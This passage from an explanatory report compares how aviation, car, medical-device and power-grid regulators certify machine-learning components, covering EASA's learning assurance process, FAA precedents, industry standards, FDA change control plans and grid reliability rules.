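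A workable rule would have to define a near miss by something measurable, such as braking above a set force or passing within a set distance of a pedestrian, because otherwise companies that reported near misses more honestly would appear more dangerous.

The committee also wants a process that forces companies to correct the causes of incidents in systems already on the road. In the United States, the powers needed for this are split between agencies. The NTSB investigates independently but can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can order a recall. One software release can update every car in an automated fleet, but it may not fix the problem. Waymo's cars still committed school-bus violations after the company's first updates. Before closing such a case, a regulator could require the company's cars to pass staged tests with a stopped school bus, in different light and from different directions.

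## How learned components are certified in aviation, vehicles, medicine and the power grid

An aircraft maker must involve the regulator early in the design to put a neural network in a cockpit, while an American carmaker can sell a car with one without prior federal approval. The National Academies committee describes the difference less starkly, writing that the FAA generally takes part early in development and NHTSA more often near the end. It finds that such sector-specific ("vertical") rules must be harmonised with general ("horizontal") AI rules.

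### General AI rules and sector rules

Horizontal rules cover every use of AI, so they can fit a particular machine badly. A general rule might require that a person can always stop the system. That makes sense for software that sorts job applications, but Auto GCAS has to act when the pilot is unconscious.

The EU's AI Act is the main law that applies across sectors. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight. Makers of medical devices must meet these duties directly, on top of the existing device rules. For aircraft and cars, the bodies that write the sector's rules must instead take the duties into account. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation law (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2026).

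As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to products from August 2027 and to safety components of electricity supply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as August 2028 for products and December 2027 for electricity supply, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready.

The United States has no equivalent law. The committee notes that President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order, which had moved towards horizontal regulation. Harmonisation is therefore mostly a European problem, although American companies that sell in Europe also face it.

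In early 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third. As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements, but a working group formed in late 2023 is writing a successor, TS 22440, that will set them. The National Academies committee expects TS 22440 to become the foundation for later standards on cars, industrial machinery and process control, though it was still a draft when the committee wrote its report.

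The committee also lists six sector standards with safeguards for machine learning under development, including ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for flight software. The list is a poor guide to aviation because DO-178C is the standard engineers have most trouble applying to neural networks. The committee's chapter on regulation also omits EASA's March 2024 guidance and the new standard that the aviation industry has been preparing since 2019.

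### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning offers guidance that companies can use until binding rules exist. The paper sorts applications into three levels by how much authority the software has. At Level 1, the software assists a person, who makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. The paper covers only the first two levels.

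The central idea is learning assurance. Conventional assurance gives regulators confidence that engineers have found and corrected the mistakes in a design, and learning assurance extends this to mistakes in the data and training. EASA draws the process as a W because it adds a second V, for the learned component, to the usual V-model. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the stages are roughly as follows.

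1. **Planning.** The company describes how it will carry out every later stage and what evidence it will produce.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers write down what the component must do and the conditions it must handle. They start from the operational domain of the whole system, then add conditions that matter only to the component, such as camera blur from vibration. They also have to specify how the system will monitor whether it is inside its domain, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data.
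3. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean the images, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. They keep a trail from each finished data set back to its sources, so that someone else could repeat each operation.
4. **Preparation for learning.** Before training, they choose the type of network and the loss function, and set acceptable levels for accuracy, robustness and stability.
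5. **Training.** They train the network, check it on the validation images and repeat until it performs well enough. They have to show that the training is reproducible, and assess the effect of any later compression of the network.
6. **Verification of the trained model.** They measure its performance on the test images, which share no data point with the other two sets.
7. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machines that trained it, and check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour.
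8. **Integration.** They verify the component against its requirements and return to the ordinary process for testing the whole system.

This is close to the committee's revised V-model, including its detectors for unfamiliar inputs and for departures from the domain.

EASA also wants companies to assess whether pilots will lose skills by relying on the software, and to maintain those skills through training. A factory supervisor who rarely takes over from a robot can lose skills in the same way.

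### Two objectives that are hard to meet

EASA expects the data to be complete, which means covering the whole domain. One suggested check is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. If engineers split distance from the runway into ten bands, light into five and visibility into four, they get 200 boxes. With 100,000 images, the average box holds 500, but the box for a distant runway at dusk in haze may be empty, in which case the engineers know they need to collect images of those conditions.

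The check has the same weaknesses as a scenario catalogue. The number of boxes grows quickly with each added condition, and conditions that nobody listed have no box. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible image background, and concludes from its MLEAP research project that judging completeness usually takes extensive case-by-case work by experts.

The other objective is to put a number on how much worse the network could perform in service than in training. EASA cites a bound from statistical learning theory:

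gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of network could label in every possible way. Suppose d is a million, n is 10 million and δ is 1 per cent. The bound would then allow a gap of up to 0.55, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong more than half the time in service. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples.

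EASA acknowledges that such bounds usually demand an unreasonable amount of data for large networks. It suggests a bound based on test data instead, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. In a standard version, the number of independent test examples needed to estimate the error rate to within ε is:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 26,500 examples, which a company could collect. The same formula gives the 26,400 samples in Pai's calculation for the No Entry sign detector. The result holds only if the test images come from the same mix of conditions as real landings, so it depends on the completeness check that EASA leaves largely to experts.

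EASA warns that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. Where companies can't open the "AI black box", it expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

### What aviation regulators accept

Because of these difficulties, EASA limits how much can depend on a learned component. It sets the limits by assurance level.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | EASA's initial position |
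|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Not accepted |
| B | Death or serious injury of a few people | Not accepted |
| C | Lesser injuries, or much more work for the crew | Accepted for supervised learning |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | Accepted for supervised and unsupervised learning |

In ordinary design, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower assurance level because other parts of the system protect against its failure. EASA does not currently allow this within a learned component. It also won't accept a component that keeps learning in service.

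The FAA is moving in the same direction, but it offers less guidance and relies more on individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two regulators in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the certification process well and would also benefit from a smoother one.

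The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap sets out seven principles. The FAA wants to use existing rules where they still work, rely on industry standards, and begin with functions that can do little harm. It also wants companies to gain experience in lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will begin with learned AI. It also warns against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the designers.

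The clearest precedent is a Collins system that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The system is at level D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network had to meet all the normal requirements of that level.

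The FAA's approval is a real but small step, because it covers a method of showing compliance for a component whose failure hardly matters and whose function is unusually easy to specify. The network stands in for a known algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right altitude for as many test cases as they like. Nobody can calculate the right answers this way for a network that recognises runways in haze, let alone one that recognises pedestrians.

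In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses under study that are more ambitious than an altitude adviser: visual landing, spotting other aircraft, and finding debris on runways.

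### A standard that keeps slipping

Aviation regulators usually accept each other's approvals because they rely on the same industry standards. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They first reviewed existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which outlined what a new standard would need. David Redman, whose AFE 87 report described the problems with code coverage, edits the new standard.

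The draft follows the same W shape as EASA's process. EUROCAE opened it for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The accompanying examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

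The first edition will cover only levels C and D, which excludes any function whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The committee, which includes the regulators, left out levels A and B because it couldn't agree on guidance for them.

The FAA and EASA have different worries about the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA fears it will come too late to support its own rules. The FAA objects that it emphasises how a company develops a network over how the finished network performs. It wants companies to set requirements and supply evidence for six properties of the trained model:

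- its precision, meaning how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational domain;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA has a good point, because a team could follow every stage of the W and still produce a detector that misses people in wheelchairs, and only measuring the detector would reveal this. But the failure rates at levels A and B are too low to measure, so conventional software qualified for those levels through evidence about how it was developed. The FAA's evidence may be enough by itself for levels C and D. Certifying learned components at levels A and B will probably require both measurements and evidence about the development process, along with independent safeguards.

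If the FAA and EASA don't converge, companies will have to certify the same component twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues think could make some uses too expensive to pursue. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review progress on certification and flight-deck automation together.

### EASA's proposed rules

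EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules would turn the main themes of the concept paper into detailed specifications for meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover software that assists people or works with them. A second proposal is to apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said this proposal would follow in 2026.

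The comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Binding rules for a particular kind of aircraft equipment are therefore at least two steps away.

EASA's exploratory work is further ahead. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 systems, in which the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026). It took comments on the draft until 12 August. EASA is now studying operations without a human user, but it does not accept learned components whose failure could seriously injure someone.

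### Cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles by declaring that they meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA can test cars after they go on sale and order a recall if it finds a defect. The committee describes NHTSA as involved near the end of development, which somewhat overstates how early the agency gets involved. The federal standards contain no test of how well an automated car drives. States can add requirements, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

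In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend several standards that assume a human driver, such as those for windscreen wipers and gear displays. These changes would remove regulatory obstacles for cars without a steering wheel, but they wouldn't require a company to show that its software can detect pedestrians.

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a design before the company may sell it. They apply UN Regulation 157 to automated lane keeping, the set of driving scenarios that the National Academies committee compares to a driving test. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. UN negotiators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that would require a manufacturer to submit a safety case and show that it manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's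 life.

Type approval meets the committee's demand for proof before use much better than self-certification does. But it still has the limits the committee saw in any fixed set of test scenarios, so much of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

Two documents help companies write a safety case. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 at the end of the committee's period, extends the existing car standards to AI components. It covers their safety requirements, data, the argument that they are safe enough, and monitoring after release. Both documents are voluntary in the United States, and a company can choose to follow only parts of them.

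### Medical devices and planned changes

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has authorised more than a thousand that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Many were authorised after the maker showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The total is much larger than in aviation, mainly because a doctor normally makes the final decision.

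The National Academies committee says that relying on a practitioner is generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where compliance shouldn't depend on human intervention. The cruise-altitude adviser also leaves the decision to a person, but a bad recommendation would mostly waste fuel, whereas a missed tumour can kill the patient. A doctor who has come to trust the software may not double-check its result. EASA likewise says that in aviation, putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

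Medicine is ahead of the other sectors on updates. A device maker would normally need a new FDA review for any significant change, which discourages it from retraining a network on new data. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, such a plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the company intends to make;
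2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each new version must pass;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 92 per cent of cases overall and at least 90 per cent on every scanner and in every age group. The company can release the new version without another submission only if it meets these thresholds. A version that looked for tumours would need a new submission because it has a different purpose.

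The committee's outer loop requires frequent updates, but Redman and colleagues want a new certification before each one. Approving a plan for updates in advance is the best way any regulator has found to handle this conflict between retraining and certification, because the regulator can examine the method once and leave the company to apply it.

The plan is only as good as its tests, however. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, each with an independent chance. The probability that at least one passes is:

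1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company could then release a bad version in good faith. A sensible protocol would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one. The plan also covers only changes somebody foresaw. A carmaker with a similar plan could retrain its detector on a new type of scooter if the plan allowed for new vehicles, but a newly discovered kind of hazard would probably need a review of the whole safety case.

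### The power grid

In the United States, NERC, a non-profit organisation, writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. States regulate most local distribution. The standards apply to the companies that plan and run the grid, not to the products they buy. Nobody certifies a learned component for the grid the way the FAA certifies one for an aircraft.

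The standards instead require the system to survive failures. Planners must show, for example, that the grid can lose any single large generator or transmission line without cascading blackouts. This requirement resembles the FAA's rule on single failures, and it also protects against some software errors. Suppose a neural network forecasts demand of 20,000 megawatts for tomorrow afternoon, and the operator holds 1,200 megawatts in reserve. The reserve would cover an error of 2 per cent, or 400 megawatts. It would not cover an error of 8 per cent, or 1,600 megawatts, which could occur in a heatwave unlike any in the training data.

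Forecasting suits machine learning well because operators can check each forecast against the actual result the next day. Control is harder because a learned controller that switches equipment within seconds leaves little time for a person to intervene, and many controllers trained on the same data could make the same mistake at once. Engineers can prove more about small grid-planning networks than about camera networks, as the 2026 verification competition showed, but no reliability standard requires such proof.

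The National Academies scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 and 27 October 2026. Its draft programme covered current uses, the workforce, data and governance, and the role of people in running the grid. Participants were to discuss whether AI agents could realistically run the grid autonomously, a question regulators in the other sectors have mostly postponed. Written proceedings are to follow.

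### The sectors compared

| Sector | What the regulator approves | When | On what evidence | May the component change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU and US | The aircraft or equipment, including its software | Before use, with early involvement | Safety assessment, development records and test results | Yes, after the company assesses the effects and repeats the affected work; no learning in service |
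| Cars, US | Nothing in advance at federal level | After sale, through tests and recalls | The company's own declaration | Yes, without prior federal approval |
| Cars, UN rules | The type of vehicle or system | Before sale | Set scenarios and an audit of the company's safety work | Yes, but changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| Medical devices, US | The device for a stated use | Before sale for most AI devices | Comparison with an existing device, or clinical evidence | Yes, within an approved plan; otherwise significant changes need a new review |
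| Power grid, US | Reliability standards, not components | Continuous oversight of operators | Planning studies, records and audits | Yes, if the operator still meets the standards |

How strictly a sector regulates learned components depends more on the sector's history than on how dangerous the component is. A neural network that can kill a pedestrian needs no federal approval before it is used in an American car, while one that suggests a cruising altitude for an aircraft went through a formal agreement with the FAA. This difference is hard to justify by risk. Defenders of the American car rules can argue that requiring advance approval would have delayed robotaxis such as Waymo's, which seem to prevent injuries, but the same rules would also allow a much worse system.

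### Which of the committee's demands the rules meet

Aviation, medicine and UN vehicle approval meet the committee's basic demand that manufacturers show a system is safe enough before broad use, but American car regulation doesn't require this. The committee's proposed review boards would add the most to American car regulation, since aviation companies and medical device makers already have to discuss their evidence with a regulator.

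The committee also wants continuous assessment after deployment, with monitoring built into the system and periodic checks by auditors. EASA's guidance comes closest. It requires data recording for monitoring safety and investigating accidents, but it isn't binding yet. The FDA's change plans cover the next step, where engineers turn what they have learned into a safe update, but the plans permit improvements without requiring companies to make them.

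Harmonisation has been slow. EASA is translating the AI Act's duties into aviation terms, as the committee envisaged, but has not finished the first of two proposals. The industry standard meant to support these proposals is late and only goes up to level C.

The rules fall well short of the openness the National Academies committee wants, which would let the public know which data sources trained a deployed system. EASA's process produces a detailed record of those sources, but as evidence for the regulator. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the record private, since a good data set is expensive to build. They could still publish a summary of how many images show night scenes or wheelchair users, without releasing the images.

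No regulator has met the committee's most ambitious demand, which is for verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. EASA asks for something similar but relies on expert judgement to decide whether the data cover the domain. It therefore refuses to accept learned components at levels A and B, which is more honest than certifying them on evidence nobody has.
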